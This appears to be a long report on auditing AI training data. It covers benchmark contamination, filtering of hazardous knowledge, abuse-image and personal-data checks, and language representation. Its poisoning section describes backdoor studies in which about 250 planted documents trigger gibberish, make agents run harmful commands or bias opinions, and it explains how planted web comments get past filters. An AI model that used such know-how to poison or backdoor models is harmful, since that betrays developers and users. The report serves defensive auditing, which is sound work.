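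Factual errors are even harder to test for, because a program can't reliably decide what is true and most documents make many claims. An auditor could draw random pages from a few subjects in which mistakes are dangerous, such as drug doses, and ask two specialists to check the main claims on each. If they checked 500 claims and found 25 false, the error rate would be 5%. That rate alone is a poor measure of the risk, because novels, satire and historical texts contain many false statements that a model can learn from safely. A false claim that appears on hundreds of websites is more worrying, and once the specialists find one, the auditor can search the whole corpus for it.

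### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination weakens the evidence behind release decisions, and the direction of the error depends on the test. If answers to a test of hacking skill leak into the training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary restrictions. It is worse when questions leak from a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the model can then look safer than it is.

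The standard check for leaked test questions is overlap matching. A program converts the test questions and the corpus to the same plain format, splits them into tokens, and looks for sequences that appear in both. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) uses sequences of 8 to 13 tokens. Shorter sequences catch more leaks but also produce more coincidental matches.

Developers often report test overlap as a share of the corpus, which can make a serious leak look trivial. *FLUX* (2026) reported overlaps in only 243 of about 62 million documents and treated the rate as negligible. But those documents overlapped with 517 test items, including 322 from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. One web page can contain a whole exam, so an auditor should ask what share of the test questions appears in the corpus.

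Some matches between benchmark items and training data are harmless. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search of samples from four corpora for items from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched. The other three had more matches, but these came from passages that the benchmark and the corpus both took from similar sources, and the matches did not reveal the answers.

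A more serious weakness of overlap matching is that it misses reworded questions. *MultiSynt/MT* warns that translated questions can get past it, and synthetic data creates the same problem within one language. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) audited web documents rewritten by AI models and found overlaps in at most 0.057% of them. This is weak evidence that the data was clean, because rewriting a leaked question tends to remove the sequences that the check looks for.

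In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the standard checks miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data for items that set the same task as a test question in different words. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the closest matches for each question, and had a language model judge whether the tasks were the same. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a basic programming test, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

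They then tried the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2 have described for removing test questions, along with several others. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The search also showed that one of the post-training datasets contained exact copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test that Ai2 had used to evaluate Olmo 3. Ai2 has since corrected this.

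It is less clear how much reworded questions inflate scores. One MBPP problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, a routine exercise that any large collection of code would include. A model that learns to do this from such examples has gained a useful skill, so its higher score is not necessarily inflated. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data with and without reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. They used four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate for MBPP. With the duplicates, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR questions whose duplicates were not in the data. But the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the experiment shows how much duplicates at that rate could raise scores but is not evidence that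 they raised Olmo 3's.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, was once the standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the problems came from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning on one of them reproduced a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem did not mention.

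OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks this applied to, so it is unknown how much memorization affected the models' scores.

Many of the tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, usually because the tests rejected correct solutions. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These faults lower scores, while contamination raises them, so a reader cannot tell whether a score is too high or too low.

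OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were broken. The company uses coding tests in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its safety decisions, so these faults affected more than its marketing. An auditor who finds contamination should therefore report which release decisions relied on the test and check that any cleaner replacement works.

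Test makers can help by keeping questions private or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their data and remove it. A canary doesn't work if someone copies the questions without it or a developer doesn't look for it.

### How few documents can poison a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depended far more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because 0.1% of a huge corpus is a great deal of text.

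"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment in which 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

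The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

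These are strong results for simple behaviours, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor with a more dangerous effect: it made an agent run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When 0.1% of the pre-training tokens were poisoned, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained one kind of trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind of trigger, even the largest agent reached only 10.5%.

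The attack was much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts that contained the second kind of trigger, and never ran it without the trigger. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Still, the results suggest that 250 documents is not a universal threshold, and that complicated behaviours may need much more poison to work reliably.

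Graf and colleagues studied a subtler effect by planting text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pre-training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations cut this gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. With the most planted text, larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning than smaller ones did, whereas in the agent experiments larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a general opinion back towards neutral but has little chance to correct a backdoor, because the fine-tuning data rarely includes the trigger.

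None of these experiments used a model close in size to today's frontier models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes that the effect of poisoning scales differently under different conditions, which is another reason not to assume one number applies everywhere. Auditors can still reasonably plan around 250 documents, because poisoning with that many has worked in practice and a method that can find 250 should also find 2,500.

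### Why random sampling fails

The sampling bound for rare material also gives the sample size an auditor needs to find planted documents. If an attacker has planted *k* documents in a corpus of *N*, a random sample needs about 3 × *N* ÷ *k* documents for a 95% chance of including at least one. With 250 planted among 10 billion, the sample needs about 120 million documents.

| Planted documents in a corpus of 10 billion | Random sample for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time at a minute each |
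|---|---|---|
| 10 million (0.1%) | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 2,500 | 12 million | About 100 working years |
| 250 | 120 million | About 1,000 working years |

If attackers needed to poison 0.1% of the documents, one person could find evidence of the attack in little more than a week. But if an attack used 250 documents, the 4,000-item hand check in China's standard would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them.

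A classifier could scan the entire corpus, but its false alarms would far outnumber its correct ones. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, a classifier that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would produce a million false alarms and at most 250 correct ones. The developer could delete every flagged document without review, since losing a million out of 10 billion would do little harm, but the classifier would then have to catch nearly all the poison. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and 100 were too few to work, the classifier would need to catch at least 96% of them.

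### Methods that work better

Controlling sources is more practical than searching for individual documents. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker posting comments on stored copies of ordinary web pages to estimate how much of the planted text would get into a corpus. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed Ai2's filters. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.13%. Ordinary filtering would therefore stop most attempts, but an attacker who tried a few hundred thousand pages could still get 250 documents in.

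A developer could remove comments before training, or treat pages that let anyone post as less trustworthy. An auditor could also concentrate on those pages. If they made up 3.4% of the finished corpus and contained all 250 planted documents, a random sample of about 4 million of them would be enough, instead of 120 million documents from the whole corpus. People couldn't read that many, but a capable AI model could examine them. Removing comments would also remove useful discussions from the training data, and source controls fail if the attacker works for a data supplier or has taken over a trusted website.

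Snapshot hashes protect against changes made to files after a dataset is compiled. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each developer downloads the files later, when they may have changed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60. If the compiler publishes a hash of each original file, the developer can reject any file that no longer matches. The check also rejects files that have changed for innocent reasons, and it doesn't help if the original was poisoned.

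Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of web pages from different crawls and flagging pages with new comments. This would narrow the search, but busy pages get new comments all the time.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns, such as a rare string of characters in unrelated documents or a sudden burst of pages from one host. It works well on large, careless operations like the Slovak content farm, which an agent found partly by counting documents per host. It is much less likely to catch a few hundred varied documents on different sites. In the agent experiments, the more effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, and one kind of trigger contained no rare string. Removing duplicates did not help against the planted comments either.

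Testing the trained model is a useful second line of defence, but ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, with average scores of 58.5% and 58.3% for the largest size. The poisoned models almost never ran the harmful command without the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had little chance of seeing this behaviour. More specialised methods look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), these methods need access to the model's internal workings and a small set of data known to be clean, which an outside auditor may not have.

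An auditor can measure how well a developer's defences against data poisoning work by adding harmless marked documents to a copy of the raw data and running it through the usual filters. If 1,000 go in and 50 come out unflagged, the defences missed about 5% of that kind of document. The figure would not apply to poison that looks very different, so the test should include several kinds of document, some written by people who have studied the filters.

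Since no method can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend also limiting what an agent can do once it is in use. A developer can run it in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures can stop a harmful command even if nobody finds the documents that caused it. They offer much less protection against a model that gives biased advice or writes subtly faulty code, because there may be no obviously dangerous action to block.

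## Searching for hazardous, illegal and private content

Checking for one specific kind of harmful material is usually easier than searching for poisoned documents, because the auditor can describe the target in advance and has examples to compare with. Recent experiments and disclosures show how well such checks work for dangerous scientific knowledge, images of child sexual abuse and personal information.

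### How to build a targeted check

Specialists begin by defining the category. "Biological weapons" is too broad, because it covers both a history of the Cold War and a laboratory protocol. A usable definition describes the knowledge that would help someone do harm, and includes real examples of documents that belong in the category and documents that don't. The specialists should settle the definition before anyone runs the search. Otherwise the developer could narrow it until there is little left to report.

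Running a capable AI model on 10 billion documents would be expensive, so auditors first narrow the corpus with a cheap rule. Typically, a program selects every document that contains enough words from a list. The rule should be broad, because documents it misses never reach the later steps. A trained classifier then scores the selected documents, and those above a chosen threshold count as hits.

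Finally, to estimate the check's precision and recall, people read random samples of the documents it flagged and the documents it passed. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of hazardous documents that the check flags.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents. With a strict threshold, the check flags 1,000 documents, of which 700 are hazardous, so precision and recall are both 70%. With a loose threshold, it flags 50,000, of which 980 are hazardous, so recall rises to 98% and precision falls to about 2%.

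The better threshold depends on what the developer does with the hits. If it deletes them, losing 49,000 harmless documents hardly matters, unless they include most of the useful papers on virology. If someone has to read each hit, the loose threshold means more than 800 hours of work at a minute per document.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether this kind of search can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They trained language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology, meaning research that could be used for both good and harm. To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, they measured "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless on its own. Most of their test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public set written by experts.

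The researchers built their keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers containing proxy knowledge. They dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage. The keyword search alone cleared 91.58% of the pre-training documents.

For the second stage, they trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. They set a very cautious threshold, removing a whole document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

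In tests, the keyword list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set without ordinary web pages and 44% on a larger one that included them. Precision was probably much lower in the real corpus, because over a third of the documents in the larger test set contained proxy knowledge. The keyword list removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, while a version of the full pipeline with a classifier threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94%. If the true share of documents with proxy knowledge is close to the lower figure, about eight in nine of the documents the keyword list removed were harmless.

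The classifier also mistakenly removed documents including a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, a page about a cancelled college basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion of web text and then 50 billion of a richer mix with more science. The filtered models repeated some of their remaining data to reach the same total. The table compares three of them. Random guessing would score 25% on either test of proxy knowledge.

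| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list in both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

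The filtered models scored close to chance when the researchers hid the answer options and measured which answer each model rated most likely. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that gap may reflect skill at spotting the right option rather than knowledge of biology, although the researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

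The filters did little damage to general ability. The third model's higher average is weak evidence that filtering helps, because most of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Running both filtering stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

The most impressive result is the filtered models' resistance to attackers who have a copy of the model and try to teach it the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Those safeguards also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text,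 which did not have this effect on the filtered models.

That is still a modest barrier in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect good material than to get the computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker who can reuse someone else's collection wouldn't have to pay that.

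Filtering offered little protection when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer using a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still use facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

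This weakness matters for agents that can search the web. But as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can search for dangerous text can also read it without the model's help. The model adds the most danger when the text is easy to find but hard to understand.

The models in this experiment were small, worked only with text and had no training as assistants. They answered short factual questions, which is very different from helping someone through a complicated project. The results are good evidence that filtering can remove a body of knowledge from a small model, but weaker evidence about what a frontier model could still do after filtering.

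### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If an article about indoor farming contains one sentence about disease, a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep it out of models while preserving related subjects such as biology.

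To get examples with a label on every token, the researchers first identified about 600 patterns of activity inside an existing language model that corresponded to medical content, and labelled the tokens that triggered them. They then trained a small classifier on these examples and ran it over the pre-training data. One version of the filter kept the medical tokens in the new model's input but did not train the model to predict them. Another replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

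The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with the medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The two methods probably differed less in their effect on usable knowledge, because models trained with either method scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. However, the token-filtered models gave clearly worse written answers to health questions.

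Token filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to undo the blank-marker version as to undo a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much data as undoing unlearning.

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be hard to control when users ask about it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with blanked-out tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

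Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but frontier models are far larger than any in the study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn from the few examples that slip through. Labelling mistakes also weaken filtering, which became much less effective when the researchers randomly flipped a small share of the labels. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, but this removed more useful text.

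If a filter removes tokens rather than whole documents, the auditor should ask for the share of tokens removed in each subject, because the number of deleted documents is a poor measure of such filtering. The auditor should also find out whether the model still received the removed tokens as input during training, since the version of token filtering that allowed this was easier to undo.

### The filter that failed on gpt-oss

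Filtering doesn't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss, a model the company released for anyone to download. The paper suggests that success may depend on how a developer builds the filter. A precise comparison wasn't possible because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering.

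One possible explanation is that the filter covered too little. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing an entire scientific or engineering field can produce lasting ignorance, but removing a niche topic within a science does not. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

Filtering seems poorly suited to preventing bad behaviour, as opposed to keeping dangerous facts out of a model. In earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests.

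An auditor shouldn't accept "we filtered weapons-related content" as evidence that a model lacks knowledge about weapons. Few developers could afford to train a frontier model twice to measure a filter's effect, but they could train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and publish the difference.

### Matching known abuse images

Developers search for images of child sexual abuse mainly by comparing the hashes of images in the dataset with those of known abuse images. Ordinary hashes catch only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Developers therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. They have to decide how similar two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match.

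In the United States, much of this work depends on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse and passes them to the police. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

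Hash matching cannot recognise an image that nobody has added to the list of known abuse images, such as a recent photograph or a newly generated fake. Because the list keeps growing, a developer that has already scanned its data should scan it again before release. A classifier can look for abuse images that are not on the list, but an outside auditor would struggle to test it because possessing such images is a crime in most countries.

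The best-known failure involved LAION-5B, a public list of five billion web images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that LAION-5B's makers took it down in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel found that it linked to abuse images. They released a new version in August 2024 without the links to the abuse images that searches had detected. Removing those links could not change the copies people had already downloaded or the models trained on them.

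Amazon scanned its own AI training data and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had removed the files before training. It said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives.

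Amazon's scan of billions of items flagged 1,098,047 images and videos. The company later reported that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of these as abuse material, a precision of 0.4%. Since the company scanned at least two billion items, it found no more than about two known abuse images or videos per million.

The false positives did little harm to the training data. But Amazon also reported every hit to NCMEC, which could not act on the reports because they did not show where the files came from. In January Amazon said it lacked the necessary data. It has since withdrawn the false reports and supplied web addresses for the confirmed images, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

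The public also misunderstood the numbers for months. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the same box on NCMEC's form for any report connected with generative AI. In July 2025 the press took 380,000 such reports from Amazon as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. When auditors publish a count, they need to state what they searched for, where they looked and whether anyone checked the hits.

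Other developers have disclosed less. The Star reports that Google and OpenAI scan their training data and have reported suspected abuse images to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic also said they search their training data, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such images from it. A company with no reports may have cleaner data, less image data or a stricter threshold, and an outsider can't tell which without the details of its scan.

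Even the total number of reports of abuse material in AI training data is uncertain. In January, an NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as "a handful", but in March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted more than 12,000 such reports in 2025.

### Personal data in DataComp CommonPool

Personal information is harder to define than a known illegal image. A programmer can write a pattern for credit card numbers but not for someone's account of a neighbour's illness. Even simple patterns can give misleading results, as Elazar and colleagues found when they searched image captions for phone numbers.

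Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions that researchers released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. CommonPool's makers had warned that it was very likely to contain sensitive data. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés.

That is about one image in 94,000, so a random sample of 4,000 would have roughly a 4% chance of containing any résumés. A search of the captions could also miss them, because the name, address and work history on a résumé appear in the image itself. An auditor of image data needs software to extract the text from images before searching it for personal details.

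CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy by blurring faces. In their own test, the face detector had a recall of 90.5% and a precision of 75.9%. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real human faces. Because even a detector with high recall can miss many faces in a dataset this large, developers should report the estimated number of misses along with the recall.

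Users can also turn the blurring off. CommonPool is a table of web addresses, and each user downloads the images with a program that blurs faces by default. The table lists the position of every face the detector found, so someone could use it to find and collect faces.

Hong and colleagues are sceptical of opt-outs, because people can only ask for their information to be removed if they know it is in a dataset. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, but one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

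It is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool. Its makers intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use, and people had downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times. A model won't necessarily output a passport number from its training data, but the developer still has a reason to remove the number and to test whether the model has memorised others like it.

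### Why targeted checks fall short

Targeted checks can miss hazards that nobody has defined yet. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from papers that experts had already recognised as relevant, so it could miss a new technique with its own vocabulary. Hash lists can miss new images for the same reason. Specialists can update a definition only after someone has noticed the danger.

Finding dual-use text is often easier than deciding what to do with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, points out that research on pathogens can help people develop vaccines as well as weapons, and that knowledge of cyberattacks helps people defend computer systems. It argues that removing all such material would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

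Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version that has the knowledge the filtering removed. They found that a developer could add this knowledge back without retraining the model from scratch. This would preserve more of the benefit, but the developer would have to protect a dangerous model from theft and decide whom to trust.

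Many checks also work much better in English than in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, and think this may be why it wrongly removed some translation exercises. Missing hazardous documents is more dangerous than removing harmless ones. If a third of the hazardous documents are in other languages, a filter that catches 98% of the English ones and none of the others has an overall recall of only about 65%. Developers should therefore publish recall separately for each major language and not assume that a translated keyword list works as well as the original.

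Even after a perfect search, a model might still infer what its developer removed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation methods to help with a harmful task. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered information, but consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from realistically filtered data.

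Searching documents cannot establish whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from its training data, because the dangerous conclusion may not appear in any document. Cruder measures, such as the amount and variety of data on a subject, may give some warning. If a filtered model later does well on a test of dangerous knowledge, the auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the filter missed some documents or the model inferred the answers from what remained. The auditor would have to search the remaining data for the answers, and failing to find them would still be only weak evidence that the model had inferred them.

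## Measuring bias and representativeness

Bias in a corpus is usually a matter of proportion. Each document may be harmless, yet together they leave some people out or give a distorted picture of them. To measure bias, an auditor has to compare the corpus with something outside it, whereas a search for weapons manuals or abuse images looks for documents that should not be there. Representativeness is how closely the make-up of the data matches that of a target population, so the result can depend on which population the auditor chooses.

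### Choosing the target population

The broadest target is the whole world, which suits a general-purpose chatbot that people can use anywhere. Auditors usually break it down by language, because developers know the language of most documents but rarely know who wrote them.

A company that builds a tool for German engineers could reasonably judge how representative its training data is by comparing it with the tool's expected users. But people seldom use a model that works badly in their language, so a developer that predicts demand from past use will find the least demand in the languages where its data is poorest.

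A model can affect people who don't use it. If immigration officers use a model to summarise asylum claims, the officers may all work in English while some applicants write in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Training data that represented the officers perfectly could still leave the model unable to read those applicants' claims properly.

Proportional coverage would give some small groups very little text. Fijian, with about 350,000 speakers, would get about 420 million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion. Equal coverage would give every group the same amount. Split among the world's 7,000 or so languages, the same corpus would need 1.4 billion tokens for each, which is far more text than most of them have. A guaranteed minimum for each language is more practical.

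For a general-purpose frontier model, the best default target population seems to be the world's speakers. The auditor should also compare the data with the people affected by any high-stakes use. The auditor should state the target population before calculating anything, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can probably find one that its data matches.

### Too little text, one-sided text and bad text

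Under-representation means a corpus contains too little text by or about a group. Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, has about 87 million speakers but makes up around 0.01% of the pages in Common Crawl. Adding Tagalog text would help if the developer could find more.

Skewed portrayal means the text exists but gives a one-sided picture. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media articles in public web datasets. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 8.3% of the Turkmen ones, mostly from government-controlled outlets. The figures for Russian and Chinese were only 1.0% and 0.2%, because there is so much other writing in those languages. A developer who crawled more of the same sites to fix a shortage of Uyghur text would add pages but make the picture more one-sided.

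Text can also be plentiful but unusable, like the mislabelled "Bosnian" documents in HPLT 3.0 and the Lombard boilerplate in CulturaX. Counting such documents makes a group look better represented than it is, so an auditor should exclude unusable text before calculating shares.

### Two measures of representation

The simplest measure compares a group's share of the data with its share of the target population:

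representation ratio = share of the data ÷ share of the population

A ratio of 1 means a group has exactly its proportional share, and 0.5 means it has half that share. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' language skills, lists the share of pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl that are in each of 30 languages. The table compares some of these shares with each language's share of the world population, based on 2026 speaker numbers from Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, and a world population of 8.3 billion. The speaker number for Chinese covers only Mandarin.

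| Language | Common Crawl pages | All speakers | Ratio | First-language speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 18.0% | 2.3 | 4.5% | 9.2 |
| German | 5.98% | 1.6% | 3.7 | 0.9% | 6.5 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 14.3% | 0.35 | 11.9% | 0.42 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 6.8% | 0.69 | 5.9% | 0.79 |
| French | 4.61% | 4.0% | 1.1 | 0.9% | 5.1 |
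| Portuguese | 2.53% | 3.2% | 0.78 | 3.0% | 0.83 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 3.1% | 0.36 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 1.0% | 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.03 |

How well a dataset represents a language depends heavily on the target population. Indonesian has about a third of its proportional share if the target includes everyone who speaks it, but slightly more than its share if the target includes only first-language speakers. French is close to proportional by the first measure and has five times its share by the second.

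Czech is more over-represented than English relative to its total number of speakers. It has about 10 million speakers and 1.15% of the pages, so its share of pages is more than 9 times its speakers' share of the world's population. Hindi is under-represented. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages, puts Hindi at about 0.2% of Common Crawl. With 611 million speakers, its ratio is about 0.03.

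To describe the whole corpus with one number, an auditor can use the total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between two distributions:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of the data − share of the population|

The distance runs from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for no overlap. The calculation uses first-language speakers because both sets of shares must add up to 100%, and counting all speakers would count someone who speaks three languages three times. English's share of pages exceeds its share of first-language speakers by 36.6 percentage points, German's by 5.1, Japanese's by 4.2, French's by 3.7 and Indonesian's by 0.2. The other languages in the table fall short, as do the remaining languages as a group. Surpluses and shortfalls must cancel out, so the distance equals the sum of the surpluses, about 50%. To match the world's first languages, Common Crawl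 would have to replace about half its pages with pages in other languages. The true distance is somewhat larger, because grouping the remaining languages offsets the surpluses of some, such as Czech and Polish, against the shortfalls of others.

A distance is useful for comparing two versions of a corpus, but it can hide the loss of a small group's data. For example, deleting every Tamil page would change the distance by no more than 0.05 percentage points. An auditor should therefore also publish the ratio for each group.

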